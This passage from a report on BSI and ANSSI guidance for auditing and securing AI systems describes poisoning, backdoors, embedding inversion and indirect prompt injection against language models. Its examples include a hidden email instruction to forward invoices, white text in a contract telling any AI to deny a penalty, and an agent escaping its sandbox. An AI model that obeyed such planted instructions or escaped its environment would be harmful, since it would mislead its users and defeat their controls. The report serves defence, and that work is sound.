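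A cell records how well auditors can check that aspect at that stage, not how good the system is. A very secure model would still score poorly in a security cell if auditors had no practical way to confirm its security. The partners wanted to use these ratings to compare systems and to repeat the exercise over time.

*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), by BSI, TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI, reports that methods for auditing some aspects of AI systems, including risk management, were already well developed, while other aspects needed more research and new tools. IT security was one of the aspects that needed more work, according to *BSI veröffentlich Whitepaper zur Prüfbarkeit von KI-Systemen*, a news report on the paper. The news report also says the partners did not design the paper's matrix as a formal certification scheme.

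The result fits the insurer's case, where the auditor could easily check the risk register but could hardly assess the quality of the attack tests. It is limited evidence, though, because the partners filled in the matrix from the talks at a one-day workshop. The ratings reflect what those specialists knew about, and different speakers might have led to different ratings. A year later, the BSI's slides still described the methods and tools for auditing AI systems and putting the AI Act into practice as either missing or not yet practical enough.

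### The newer catalogues

The BSI has continued to publish criteria, increasingly with the AI Act in mind.

| Catalogue | Date | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | February 2021 | AI cloud services | Available; no update planned |
| QUAIDAL | July 2025 | Quality of training data | Published as a draft |
| Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance | 2025 | Banks and other financial companies | Published |
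| Catalogue for the federal administration | 2025 | AI in federal authorities | Published |
| A5 | July 2026 | AI systems in general | Draft; comments closed on 31 August 2026 |

QUAIDAL covers training data, for which the AI Act sets requirements such as relevance, accuracy and completeness. The BSI breaks these abstract requirements down into building blocks, then measures, and finally metrics and methods (Silicon Saxony, *BSI*, 2025). The QUAIDAL draft has ten quality criteria and 143 metrics and methods. It focuses mainly on documentation and data management, according to Heise's *Data quality*.

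For a model that recognises traffic signs, the requirement might be accuracy, with correct labels as the building block. The measure would be to have a second person relabel a random sample of the pictures, and the metric would be the share of labels on which the two people disagree. This would be an improvement for many developers, since Berghoff and colleagues cite data sets in which up to 30% of the labels may be wrong.

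The same check is much less reliable against an attacker. If 50 of 100,000 pictures show a stop sign with a yellow note and a false label, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. A reviewer who finds one may mistake it for an ordinary labeling error, correct it and move on, leaving the other 49 in the data. Data quality and protection against poisoning overlap, but a developer could score well on data quality and still have a backdoor in the model.

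The BSI's finance catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. The BSI combines questions about an organisation's processes with technical tests, covering topics including robustness, data quality and IT security, and asks for regular audits. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes this catalogue and the one for the federal administration as the agency's first industry-specific ones. Both firms are consultancies with an interest in presenting new criteria as important, but the catalogue fills a gap in ENISA's multilayer framework, which has no entry for finance.

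A5, short for AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, is the most ambitious of the five. According to usd's *A5* (2026), it is meant for everyone who develops, operates or oversees an AI system, and its first module applies to any technology and any use. The audit method again follows C5 and ISAE 3000. usd's claim that the BSI is providing criteria and a method for the first time understates AIC4's role, although AIC4 covered only the information security of cloud services. If the German bill on the AI Act passes, A5 would be an obvious starting point for the binding test requirements that the BSI would help write.

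A general module's criteria apply equally to a chatbot and a brake controller. Auditors can use them to check whether the provider tested for manipulated inputs, but the criteria can hardly specify which inputs to try.

### What a sample can and cannot prove

BSI researchers wrote in 2020 that AI systems are hard to audit because a tester can try only a sample of the inputs a model might receive, and the model's behaviour on that sample proves little about its behaviour on the rest.

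Even small systems have an enormous number of possible inputs. LeNet-5, a simple network that reads handwritten digits, takes images of 28 × 28 pixels at 8 bits per pixel. It therefore has 2^(28 × 28 × 8), or 2^6272, possible inputs, which is roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. VGG-16, which recognises objects in colour photographs, has 2^1,204,224.

Most of these pictures look like television static, and no user will ever submit them, so a tester can reasonably sample only realistic ones. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 pictures drawn at random, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar pictures is below about 0.03%.

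The calculation works only if future inputs resemble the sample, and an attacker will deliberately choose inputs that don't. Pictures that fool the model may be so rare that a random test never finds one, but an attacker can calculate them efficiently. Berghoff and colleagues therefore say that a test set gives only "heuristic guarantees" of performance on new inputs and no guarantee of robustness. They report that attempts to prove mathematically that a network works correctly have produced few practical results, and they doubt that anyone will ever be able to certify this for an arbitrary AI system.

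The BSI's main defence against attacks on an AI model is to avoid relying on the model alone. A border guard watching several automatic passport gates may notice a traveller in very odd glasses, even if the glasses fool the face recognition. Extra sensors can detect a mask. These measures don't make the model more robust, but an attacker has to defeat several different defences.

Running several models side by side is less certain to help. If three models each misread 10% of altered pictures independently, a majority vote would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But their mistakes are not independent, because a picture that fools one model often fools others. According to the paper, running several models should still bring at least a slight improvement. It suggests using different types of model with different training data, but describes the benefit of this as an intuition.

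They also recommend using the simplest model that does the job well enough, or several small models that testers can examine separately. For tables of data, such as a bank's repayment records, they report that decision trees and lists of rules mostly perform better than neural networks. The easiest way to make a loan model auditable may therefore be to use one of these simpler models. This doesn't work for recognising traffic signs, where simple models perform much worse than neural networks.

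The paper proposes handling the remaining risk with something like a driving test. Passing a driving test doesn't prove that a driver will never cause an accident, but the test enforces a minimum standard, and society accepts the risk that is left. A regulator could likewise approve an AI system that passes a set test, provided that users learn about the risks and the conditions under which the assessment holds.

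Examiners can conclude somewhat less from testing an AI system than from testing a human driver. If a learner stops at one stop sign, an examiner can safely assume that a yellow sticky note on the next one will make no difference. With a neural network, examiners have to test that assumption, so they would need to include people who try to make the network fail. A person can also keep a licence for decades, while an AI system's result covers only the version tested. If the developer keeps training the system on new data, the examiners have to repeat the test, possibly at high cost.

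ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports that the TÜV organisations plan to offer three AI certificates regularly from 2027. These may soon show how such tests work in practice in Germany. For one of the certificates, inspectors will assess the risks of a particular use and check, from documents and on site, how the provider limits them. Tying the certificate to a stated use makes its claim narrower and easier to defend.

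Berghoff and colleagues also consider the possibility that no test can show a system to be safe enough. They write that particularly safety-critical uses could, in extreme cases, require a ban, which could apply to any system that relies on AI alone. They do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

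## Which risks does the BSI see in generative AI models?

The BSI wrote *Generative AI Models* for companies and public authorities that are still deciding whether to use such a model, while its audit criteria are mainly for people who check AI systems. Prospective users need to know what could go wrong even without an attacker, so Alt and colleagues list invented facts and dependence on a supplier as well as poisoning and prompt injection.

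### Three editions

The BSI (2023) published the first edition in May 2023 as *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("Large AI language models"). It covered only models that produce text. In April 2024, Alt and colleagues moved the countermeasures into their own chapter, because many of them help against several risks, and added a table matching countermeasures to risks.

The January 2025 edition added image and video generators. Its summary also mentions audio, but the risk descriptions don't cover it, and Alt and colleagues name audio generators as a possible later addition. The January 2025 edition seems to be the current one, since Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists nothing newer.

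The 2025 edition lists 28 risks, as the 2024 edition did, but Alt and colleagues merged four of the old risks into two and added two kinds of poisoning. They also provide a table that matches the old numbers to the new ones, so a company can update a risk register based on the older edition. ENISA offered no such help when it replaced its 2020 list of threats in 2021.

The BSI used a language model to help translate the paper into English, and its account of this addresses two risks. The German text was already public, so giving it to the model could not leak anything confidential. The model might have made mistakes, so people proofread the translation before the BSI published it.

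### The 28 risks

| Group | Who causes the harm | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use (R1–R9) | Nobody acting in bad faith | Dependence on the supplier; leaked inputs; misread inputs; poor output, including invented facts; biased or otherwise problematic output; insecure program code; results that nobody can reproduce or explain; excessive trust; model collapse |
| Misuse (R10–R16) | A user with harmful aims | Fake content; fake identities; research for crimes; re-identifying people in anonymised data; writing malware; placing malware where others will install it; making an application run harmful code |
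| Poisoning attacks (R17–R21) | An attacker | Tampering with training data, a knowledge base, the model itself, an evaluation model or pre-processing software |
| Privacy attacks (R22–R25) | An attacker | Recovering training data; turning embeddings back into content; copying the model; extracting chats, instructions or stored documents |
| Evasion attacks (R26–R28) | An attacker | Direct prompt manipulation; disturbing automated text processing; indirect prompt injection |

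Alt and colleagues place the risks in a lifecycle that runs from planning through data and development to operation, and number them in roughly that order within each category. Like ENISA's lifecycle, theirs has no retirement stage. Misuse and evasion risks arise mainly once the model is running, while poisoning can begin as soon as developers collect data.

The risks of proper use come partly from randomness in the models and partly from how companies supply them. A company that rents a model cannot ensure that it stays available, choose its training data or decide how the supplier protects it. The supplier may also read the company's inputs and use them for further training. Another risk is model collapse, in which models trained on too much AI-generated material begin to produce repetitive or incoherent output.

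In the misuse group, the model works as its developers intended, but someone uses it for a harmful purpose. Alt and colleagues do not consider these cases attacks on AI in the sense of IT security. They wrote in January 2025 that there was no evidence of a noticeable increase in malware due to language models, and that such models could hardly replace the expertise an attacker needs. That assessment now looks out of date, since by July 2026 attackers who use advanced models had become ENISA's main concern.

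BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), published a few months before ChatGPT appeared, had already sorted attacks on neural networks into the same three groups: evasion, poisoning and backdoors, and privacy. Generative systems then gave attackers more points of entry.

Attackers can poison the components around a generative AI model. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents from a collection at the time of a query and gives them to the model as context. An attacker who plants a false document in that collection can change the answers without altering the model. Developers may also fine-tune a model using an evaluation model, which scores its answers. If users' ratings train the evaluation model, many dishonest ratings can distort it. Software that tidies up users' requests is also a target. An attacker who made it add a brand name to every request could put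 that brand into generated images.

The privacy group includes attacks on embeddings, the long lists of numbers that systems often store to represent the meaning of documents. An attacker who obtains embeddings, along with enough examples of texts and their matching embeddings, can train a model to reconstruct the original text. Companies may overlook this risk because they assume that nobody can read embeddings. If an outside provider stores embeddings of a company's contracts, the company should protect them like the contracts themselves.

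Most of the 28 risks apply to text, image and video generators alike. Six apply only to language models. One of these is indirect prompt injection, for which Alt and colleagues knew of no realistic scenario where a generated image or video would cause the harm.

### Twenty countermeasures, and who has to act

The BSI assigns each countermeasure to developers (D), operators (O) or users (U), often to more than one. It lists the countermeasures in the order they first become useful. The stages below are approximate, since many measures apply at several points.

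| Stage | Countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Planning | M1 choosing the model and operator (O, U); M2 explainability (D, O) |
| Data | M3 detecting AI-generated content (D, O); M4 managing training and evaluation data (D); M5 protecting data and models from tampering (D); M6 ensuring data quality (D); M7 protecting sensitive training data (D, U) |
| Development | M8 training with human feedback (D, U); M9 making the model more robust (D, O); M10 protecting it from theft (D); M11 testing (D, O, U) |
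| Operation | M12 checking inputs (D, O); M13 checking outputs (D, O); M14 retrieval-augmented generation (D, O); M15 limiting access (O); M16 informing people about risks (D, O, U); M17 limiting the application's rights (O, U); M18 care with sensitive data (O, U); M19 logging and monitoring (O, U); M20 reviewing outputs before use (U) |

"Developer" here includes anyone who configures a model for a particular use, even by writing instructions for a chatbot. A small shop that rents a language model and tells it how to greet customers may therefore be both a developer and a user.

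The shop still can't carry out M4, M5, M6 and M10, which are for developers alone, and only the company that trained the model can keep poisoned pages out of its training data. The shop has to rely on M1, which suggests questions to ask before choosing a supplier, such as where the training data came from, how the supplier tested the model and which risks remain. The answers may not be very informative, and Alt and colleagues give the lack of information from suppliers as one reason why depending on them is a risk.

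The cross-reference table has a row for each risk and a column for each countermeasure. A cross means the measure makes the risk less likely or limits the damage. Excessive trust in a model's output, for example, has crosses only for explainability (M2) and informing people about risks (M16). A company worried about this risk would explain to its staff how a model can be wrong and look for a system that shows its sources.

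Careful model selection has a cross for 27 of the 28 risks and testing for 25, so these columns don't help a reader decide what to do about a particular risk. The number of crosses also doesn't show how well a company can control a risk. Recovery of training data has 13 crosses and model theft has five, but one good measure can achieve more than several weak ones. Alt and colleagues acknowledge that the table is incomplete and that the assignments are not always clear-cut.

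The row for knowledge poisoning, the planting of false documents in a system's collection, has a more serious gap. Its four crosses are for choosing the model, explainability, robustness and testing, and none covers the obvious first step of controlling who can add documents. The BSI discusses access rights under other countermeasures, such as who can access training data (M4) and who may see which documents (M14), but neither has a cross here, so a reader who looked only at this row would miss them.

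The table also can't show that a countermeasure may create a risk. Retrieval-augmented generation (M14) reduces the damage from invented facts, because users can check the passages behind an answer. But it also adds a collection of documents that an attacker could poison.

M14 can also keep documents confidential if it is used carefully. Alt and colleagues advise against relying on written instructions to control who may see which documents. If a company only instructs its assistant not to show salary files to trainees, a trainee may still be able to get them with the right prompt. It's much safer if the search never passes those files to the assistant when a trainee is asking.

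### The 2023 warning on indirect prompt injection

Researchers at CISPA, a German information security research centre, published a first report on indirect prompt injection in February 2023. The BSI covered the problem in the first edition of its paper in May. In July it issued a separate warning because companies were quickly connecting language models to websites and mailboxes, and demonstrations of the attack were spreading online.

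BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), the English version of the warning, traces the problem to language itself, since a text can give information or an order. An accountant who reads "pay this today" in a stranger's letter knows that the stranger isn't her boss, but a language model can't reliably make that distinction.

The BSI concluded that there was no known reliable defence that didn't also significantly limit what a system could do. It rated the danger as serious, but said the possible damage depended on the system's capabilities. A tool that only summarises web pages might produce a misleading summary. A chatbot connected to a mailbox could leak emails, and an autonomous agent could break out of its isolated environment and take control of the computer.

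All these examples came from working demonstrations, some of which the BSI reproduced itself. That's good evidence that the attacks were possible in 2023, but it doesn't show how often criminals used them.

The BSI advised companies to keep models away from untrusted sources or have a person approve any critical action. It also advised them to give the model only the functions it needs, run it in an isolated environment and, where possible, allow only reversible actions. The 20 countermeasures of 2025 do not include cutting off untrusted sources or keeping actions reversible. Both should be included, since they are concrete and neither requires the model to recognise an attack.

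### One hidden instruction, twelve countermeasures

The BSI's cross-reference table has 12 crosses for indirect prompt injection. Take the office worker whose assistant summarises her inbox, where one email contains a hidden instruction to forward invoices. In her case, the measures might work like this:

| Countermeasure | What it could do here |
|---|---|
| M1 Choosing the model | The company asks suppliers how they protect against injection |
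| M2 Explainability | The assistant shows which email made it act |
| M8 Human feedback | Trained reviewers mark down answers that obey instructions found in emails |
| M9 Robustness | Developers train the model on manipulated messages |
| M11 Testing | Testers send hostile emails and check the whole application, including its connection to the mailbox |
| M12 Checking inputs | Software removes hidden characters and marks where the email begins and ends |
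| M13 Checking outputs | A filter warns about a suspicious link in the summary |
| M15 Limiting access | A cap on computing power stops a planted request from slowing the system down |
| M16 Informing people | The worker learns that an attacker can influence a summary |
| M17 Limiting rights | The assistant cannot send mail, or has to ask first |
| M19 Logging and monitoring | The company notices that a request for a summary led to an outgoing email |
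| M20 Reviewing outputs | The worker reads the original email before acting on the summary |

Some of these measures are meant to stop the model from following the instruction. The BSI warned in 2023 that filters can block known attacks but are less effective against variations. If a filter has a 99% chance of catching each hostile email, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from the failures would probably do better.

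Limiting the assistant's rights (M17) is more dependable because it works even after an attacker has manipulated the model. If the assistant cannot send email, it cannot forward the invoices, but the worker then has to send her own replies.

A confirmation button is a compromise that works only if the worker notices something is wrong. The BSI compared this to confidence tricks, because a manipulated chatbot may give a convincing reason for approving a harmful action. Alt and colleagues suggest showing the worker the text that triggered the action. This would help if she sees that the request came from a stranger's email and doesn't click "yes" out of habit.

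Limiting access (M15) helps less than its cross suggests. Alt and colleagues propose blocking users whose inputs repeatedly trigger the filters. This may deter someone who attacks a chatbot directly, but here the attacker has no account, so the company would block its own employee.

The BSI does not mark care with sensitive data (M18) as a countermeasure for this risk, although it writes that an injection can have critical consequences if the model can access sensitive information and send it out. Keeping old invoices out of the assistant's reach would limit what an attacker could steal.

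With all 12 measures in place, the attacker could still try to distort the summary. The hidden text might make the assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the worker might then pay the wrong person herself. Alt and colleagues say that no method can completely and reliably prevent manipulated inputs. The company has to decide whether the time saved on reading emails is worth that risk, and it might reasonably decide differently for invoices than for newsletters.

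### The 2025 guidance on evasion

In November 2025 the BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, which covers all kinds of evasion attacks against language models. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the guidance is for developers and IT managers. The general paper is also for organisations still deciding whether to use a generative model.

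The BSI distinguishes the attacks by features such as their goal, point of entry, the component they target and whether the attacker disguises the input, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from a German crime prevention organisation. These distinctions help because a defence at one point of entry may leave another open. For example, a filter on what customers type into a chatbot does not stop an attack from a web page the chatbot reads.

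*Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* (The Decoder) sorts the defences into technical filters, secure prompt design and organisational protection. The BSI also recommends design patterns, which are reusable ways of arranging a system's parts. A pattern might separate the component that reads outside emails from the one that can send them.

The BSI suggests three basic measures for teams that don't know where to start, according to *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a blog post by the vendor ayedo. The first, "model action privilege minimisation", means giving the model as few powers as possible. The second, "labels and reasoning of data and action", seems from its name to mean that the system labels where data came from and gives a reason for each action. The third, "structured prompts", presumably keeps instructions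 and outside material in separate, marked parts of the input. All three resemble measures in the general paper, but a small team will find it easier to start with three than with 12.

The BSI took its material from public sources and checked that existing tools or software libraries already contain the countermeasures, so a company can install them without waiting for researchers. But a defence's inclusion in a popular library doesn't show how many attacks it stops.

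The BSI also offers a checklist, but warns that the guidance is incomplete and that its value depends on the case. The Decoder reports that the agency also said even leading AI companies were struggling with these attacks. A company that completes the checklist should therefore still assume that some attacks will succeed.

### Why invented facts are on a security list

At least the first nine risks on the BSI's list are not attacks. The BSI includes them because it wants readers to use the list as a starting point for their own risk analysis, and an organisation can suffer serious harm without an attacker. In a statement to the Bundestag, the BSI also named dependence on a model's manufacturer or operator as a risk, alongside poisoning and prompt injection, and asked organisations using models in critical areas to analyse such risks for their specific use.

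The case for a broad list of risks is strong. If a town's chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline for appealing against a tax bill, she can lose her right to appeal whether the model invented the date or someone planted it on a web page. Having an official check such answers would help in both cases. The BSI used the same reasoning in 2023, when it recommended human approval of critical actions partly because models make mistakes even without an attack.

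The drawback is that the categories mix attacks with weaknesses. Indirect prompt injection (R28) is an attack. The weakness that makes it possible, a model's tendency to treat any text as a possible instruction, appears separately in the proper use group, as part of "incorrect response to inputs" (R3). The rows for R28 and R3 in the cross-reference table share 11 of their 12 countermeasures, yet the town could easily list them as separate problems in its risk register.

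The 2024 edition gave this weakness its own number and title. The 2025 edition merges it with other misread inputs, such as spelling mistakes and foreign words. That makes sense in a paper that now covers three kinds of generator, but it hides what is probably the most important security weakness of language models.

The misuse group has similar problems. In one of its risks (R16), an application runs code written by a language model. If someone manipulates the model into writing harmful code, the application may expose the contents of its database. The BSI classifies this as misuse because the model is still writing code, as intended. For the company that owns the database, it is an attack, and Alt and colleagues note that it often involves prompt injection.

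Most other misuse risks barely depend on whether the town has a chatbot. Criminals can use a language model to write convincing phishing emails to its staff either way. These risks belong in the town's general security planning, but they are a poor reason to reject the chatbot.

Alt and colleagues don't rank the 28 risks, because the importance of each depends on how the model is used. The town would therefore have to sort the list before acting on it. It could start with the harm it most wants to avoid, such as a missed deadline, and list its possible causes, including invented facts, a poisoned document and a hidden instruction. It could then see which countermeasures address several causes and which miss one.

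## How does France's ANSSI secure a generative AI system?

Alt and colleagues wrote for organisations still deciding whether to use a generative model. ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) is more useful to those that have decided to use one and now have to connect it to their own files, accounts and email. Its 35 recommendations deal mainly with where to run each part of the system, who may access it, and what it may do without human approval.

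ANSSI published its security recommendations for generative AI systems in French in April 2024 and in English that September. The French text prevails if the two conflict. That text, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (ANSSI, 2024), states that the recommendations are not binding unless a regulation provides otherwise, a point missing from the translation. The first version still seems to be current, since CERT-FR (2026), the French government's incident response centre, refers readers to it in an overview of threats involving generative AI.

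### Architecture only

The guide is about systems built on large language models. It covers four uses: summarising documents, finding information or writing text from a collection of documents, running chatbots, and generating code. Users may input images or sound, but ANSSI concentrates on text output.

ANSSI covers only the system's architecture. It leaves out data quality and model performance, which it regards as business matters. It also leaves out ethics, privacy, intellectual property, business secrets and personal data, because they lie outside its expertise. For all of these topics, it refers readers to ENISA, the BSI, NIST and CNIL.

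The guide's exclusions are less strict in practice. ANSSI recommends testing the quality of a system's answers before launch and gives invented facts as one reason to leave critical decisions to people. But a company that used only this guide would get no help with biased answers or with deciding whether it may lawfully put employees' emails into the system.

### Three phases, and the parts around the model

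ANSSI divides the lifecycle into three phases, compared with ENISA's twelve. In *training*, developers select data and train or adapt a model. In *deployment*, they connect it to other software and test it. In *production*, people use it. The cycle starts again when the organisation retrains the model, although developers usually repeat only the last steps of training, such as fine-tuning. ANSSI has no phase for retirement either.

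A list of three phases suits a guide to architecture because each phase tends to have its own staff and machines. A company might train a model in a public cloud and carry out the other two phases in its own data centre. It can realistically give each of three phases its own computers, which would be impractical with twelve phases.

ANSSI's reference architecture shows the parts around the model that an attacker might use. For retrieval-augmented generation, a vector database indexes the documents that the system can search. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs, and plugins connect the model to other software, such as email. Users, developers, administrators and auditors each have their own access. ANSSI offers the architecture as an example, not a requirement.

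### Manipulation, infection and exfiltration

ANSSI takes its three classes of attack from a taxonomy by CNIL:

- *Manipulation:* the attacker hijacks the behaviour of a system in production with malicious queries. The result may be an unexpected answer, a dangerous action or a denial of service.
- *Infection:* the attacker contaminates a system during its training phase, by altering the training data or inserting a backdoor.
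- *Exfiltration:* the attacker steals information about a system in production, such as its training data, its users' data or its parameters.

These classes roughly match the evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks in the BSI's scheme, but ANSSI's definitions are narrower. ANSSI defines a query as an instruction the user sends, so an instruction hidden in somebody else's email is not a malicious query under that definition. ANSSI also limits infection to training, so a false document planted in the vector database later doesn't fit any class.

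ANSSI's six attack examples cover more ground than its definitions:

1. Someone poisons the training data.
2. Someone puts a backdoor into the system's code or the model's parameters during development.
3. Someone takes over an outside testing service and returns a misleading result.
4. Someone uses queries to extract data or to overload the system.
5. Someone controls an outside resource that the system reads, and feeds it a link to a malicious website.
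6. Someone takes over a plugin and inserts malicious code into an email the system has written.

The third, fifth and sixth examples fall outside the literal definitions, so an organisation that used the three classes as headings in its risk register could miss half of ANSSI's examples.

ANSSI also adds a fourth security property, traceability, to confidentiality, integrity and availability. After an incident, investigators need to know what the system did and who caused it.

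### Thirty-five recommendations

| Group | Numbers | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| General | R1–R17 | Analyse risks before training, assess outside software and data, restrict access, choose secure hosting, keep a way of working without AI |
| Training | R18–R21 | Use only data that users may see, protect data and files from tampering, retrain outside production |
| Deployment | R22–R24 | Secure the release process, test the system's security and its answers |
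| Production | R25–R29 | Filter inputs and outputs, control connections, limit automatic actions, isolate the system, keep logs |
| Code generation | R30–R32 | Check generated code, keep AI away from critical modules, educate developers |
| Public services | R33 | Apply stricter protection |
| Third-party tools | R34–R35 | Keep sensitive data out, review access rights |

Many of these are ordinary security measures, because ANSSI treats a generative AI system first as a standard business application. The measures below matter most for a language model.

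*Training data (R18).* A neural network cannot apply access rights to what it has learned, and it may output passages close to its training data, which ANSSI calls "regurgitation". ANSSI therefore advises organisations to assume that anyone who can use a model could obtain the data it was trained on. A company that wants an assistant to answer managers' questions about salaries should leave the salary files out of training. It can instead put them in a document store, where the software can check each person's access rights (R8).

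*Separate environments (R12).* ANSSI recommends separate networks, servers, storage and accounts for each phase, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't easily move to the next. A data scientist, for example, needs the training data but doesn't need to see the questions employees ask the live system.

Network separation cannot stop a poisoned model from reaching production by the normal route. ANSSI makes this limit clear in another document, which treats training as part of the production system's supply chain. ANSSI therefore also wants integrity checks on training data and model files (R19, R20). It strongly advises against retraining a model directly in production (R21), because a model that learns from live inputs can learn from an attacker's inputs before anyone tests the result.

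*Model files (R6).* Some file formats, including pickle, can run code when a developer loads the model, which an attacker could use to take over the developer's computer. ANSSI wants organisations to forbid pickle and use a format such as safetensors, which keeps the model's parameters separate from executable code. This takes little effort and is easy to check, but it does not protect against a backdoor in the parameters.

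*Graphics processors (R16).* Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which may handle confidential questions and documents. ANSSI recommends not sharing these GPUs with other business applications. Several AI models may share a GPU if they have the same level of sensitivity and security needs. If virtual machines share the hardware, ANSSI asks for at least a hardware filter that limits each machine's access to the GPU's memory.

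ANSSI recommends two sets of filters (R25). The first blocks malicious queries, and queries with no business purpose, before they reach the model. The second removes sensitive information and details about the model from its answers. ANSSI also recommends limiting the length of answers and advises against returning prediction scores. It describes these measures as defence in depth, meaning they are one layer of protection among several.

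*Automatic actions (R9, R27).* Under R9, the system must not be able to take critical actions, such as making a bank payment, publishing a text or reconfiguring a network, without a person. ANSSI's reason is that most language models can answer the same question differently each time and sometimes invent facts, which is a risk even without an attacker. In R27, ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or prohibiting any automatic action that follows from processing web pages or emails the company doesn't control. Forwarding a single invoice might not count as critical under R9, but R27 would still apply if such an email had triggered it.

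### One question to a company assistant

Suppose a manufacturer runs an internal assistant that can search its contracts. A trainee in purchasing asks what a supplier owes for late delivery and requests a draft complaint email.

| Step | Recommendation | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee logs in | R26: secure login and a check of her permissions | A stranger uses the assistant in her name |
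| The system records her question | R29: log user queries | Nobody can reconstruct an incident later |
| A filter checks the question | R25: block malicious queries | A query written to extract data reaches the model |
| The system searches the contracts | R8: plan access rights for additional data | She receives a confidential file on the company's negotiating limits |
| The system adds passages to her question | R29: log the calls for data and the processing before the model | The log shows a harmless question but not the document that changed the answer |
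| The model writes an answer | R16: dedicate the GPUs | Another application on the same hardware reads the contract |
| A filter checks the answer | R25: remove sensitive information | The answer includes a colleague's private phone number |
| The answer travels to her screen | R17: deal with side channels | An eavesdropper reconstructs the answer from clues such as timing |
| The assistant prepares the email | R9 and R27: require her approval | The assistant sends a legal threat to the wrong supplier |
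| The company stores the exchange | R8: decide what to use for retraining | A later model repeats the contract terms to other staff |

R15 covers outages of the assistant. The trainee needs another way to find the contract, even if it is only a shared folder.

Suppose the supplier hid a sentence in the contract, in white text, instructing any AI system to report that no penalty applies. ANSSI describes the input filter as checking users' queries, and the trainee's query is harmless. Access rights don't help either, because she is allowed to read the contract. The assistant can't send anything without her approval, but she may still believe the false answer and drop the complaint.

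R4, the recommendation that organisations assess how far they trust outside data sources, comes closest to preventing this. But the contract has been in the company's own archive since it was signed, so staff may no longer think of it as outside data. The manufacturer would benefit from recording which of its documents outsiders wrote. ANSSI discusses indirect prompt injection and cites early research on it, but its main defence is to control what the system can do after an injection.

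### When somebody else runs part of the system

ANSSI wants the risk analysis to settle who is responsible for each phase, because the protective measures depend on it.

| Arrangement | What the organisation still has to do |
|---|---|
| A contractor trains a model on the organisation's data | Make sure the contractor encrypts the data, keeps it apart from other customers' data, protects the keys and deletes it securely |
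| The organisation uses a model that a third party trained | Consider auditing the model or keeping it out of critical applications |
| The organisation stores a confidential model on hardware it does not trust | Add specific protection for the model |
| The organisation runs its system in a public cloud | Prefer a SecNumCloud provider if the data are sensitive, the system is critical or the users are not trusted (R14) |
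| The organisation puts its system on the internet | Build a secure gateway and keep internal staff directories out of the login process (R13) |
| The organisation subscribes to an online AI service | Keep sensitive data out and review the service's access rights (R34, R35) |

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's security qualification for cloud providers. Keeping a third party's model out of critical uses is probably more dependable than auditing it, since testing for hidden backdoors is still so difficult.

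ANSSI considers a model as sensitive as the data it was trained on. If a hospital trains a model on patient records and then moves the model to a cheaper cloud, it should choose that cloud as carefully as it would for the records themselves.

An employee with a document to translate needs something quicker than a risk analysis. Clusif's *Modèle de Politique de Sécurité des Systèmes d’Information (PSSI) pour l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a template that organisations can adopt as their own security policy, reuses ANSSI's attack classes and adds fixed limits for generative AI tools:

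| Data | Own data centre | Online service in Europe | Online service elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Internal | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Confidential | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Secret | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

These limits are easy to follow but crude. A provider's location in Europe is weak evidence of how well it separates its customers' data. ANSSI would presumably let an organisation process some of its secret data in its own data centre if the security there were good enough, whereas the template forbids it outright.

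### Code, public chatbots and ready-made tools

ANSSI ends its guide with three special cases. The first is program code. An ordinary model may write code with security flaws, and a compromised one may insert a backdoor. ANSSI therefore wants organisations to stop generated code from running automatically in the development environment or entering the code repository without a check. It strongly advises against using AI to write whole blocks of code for cryptography, access rights or sensitive data. In the template policy, Clusif turns this advice into an outright ban. (ANSSI and the BSI have also written separate guidance on coding assistants.)

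The second case is an AI service for the public, where an attack can also damage the organisation's reputation. ANSSI recommends training the model only on public data, analysing every query, checking answers before users see them, and making users log in. The login is awkward for some services, such as a town's chatbot, where residents would have to create an account just to ask when the town collects the rubbish.

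The third case is a ready-made third-party tool. ANSSI compares sending text to a public AI service with putting it on the provider's storage. It names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity, and tells organisations never to send them personal data, contracts, passwords or other sensitive material.

ANSSI also recommends regularly reviewing what such tools can access in the organisation's mailboxes and files, for example every month, because an update may change this access. The English translation mistranslates the advice on default rights, which should not be "trop laxistes" (too lax), as a warning against rights that are "too low". Somebody who followed the English literally might loosen the rights.

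### Turning the guide into tasks

Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub, set up a working group to find out how ANSSI's guide works in practice. According to Hub France IA's *AI Security*, the group's task was to identify what confuses experts unfamiliar with AI, which difficulties to expect, and whether any requirements are missing. Campus Cyber's *Guide d’implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2026) goes through all 35 recommendations. Its contributors came mostly from consultancies and large companies such as EDF, Renault, La Poste and BNP Paribas.

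Some of the tasks are much more concrete than ANSSI's wording:

- For R6, the organisation keeps a list of permitted file formats and scans its models for any others.
- For R9, it lists the critical actions on its systems, finds the ones AI already carries out, and adds human approval.
- For R31, developers need an "AI licence", which they get only after training. The head of security refuses it to developers on critical projects.
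- For R34, it blocks public AI tools and offers staff a similar model in-house.
- For R35, it treats the AI system as a privileged user. One option is to give the assistant the rights of whoever is asking, so the trainee's assistant could open only the files she can open herself.

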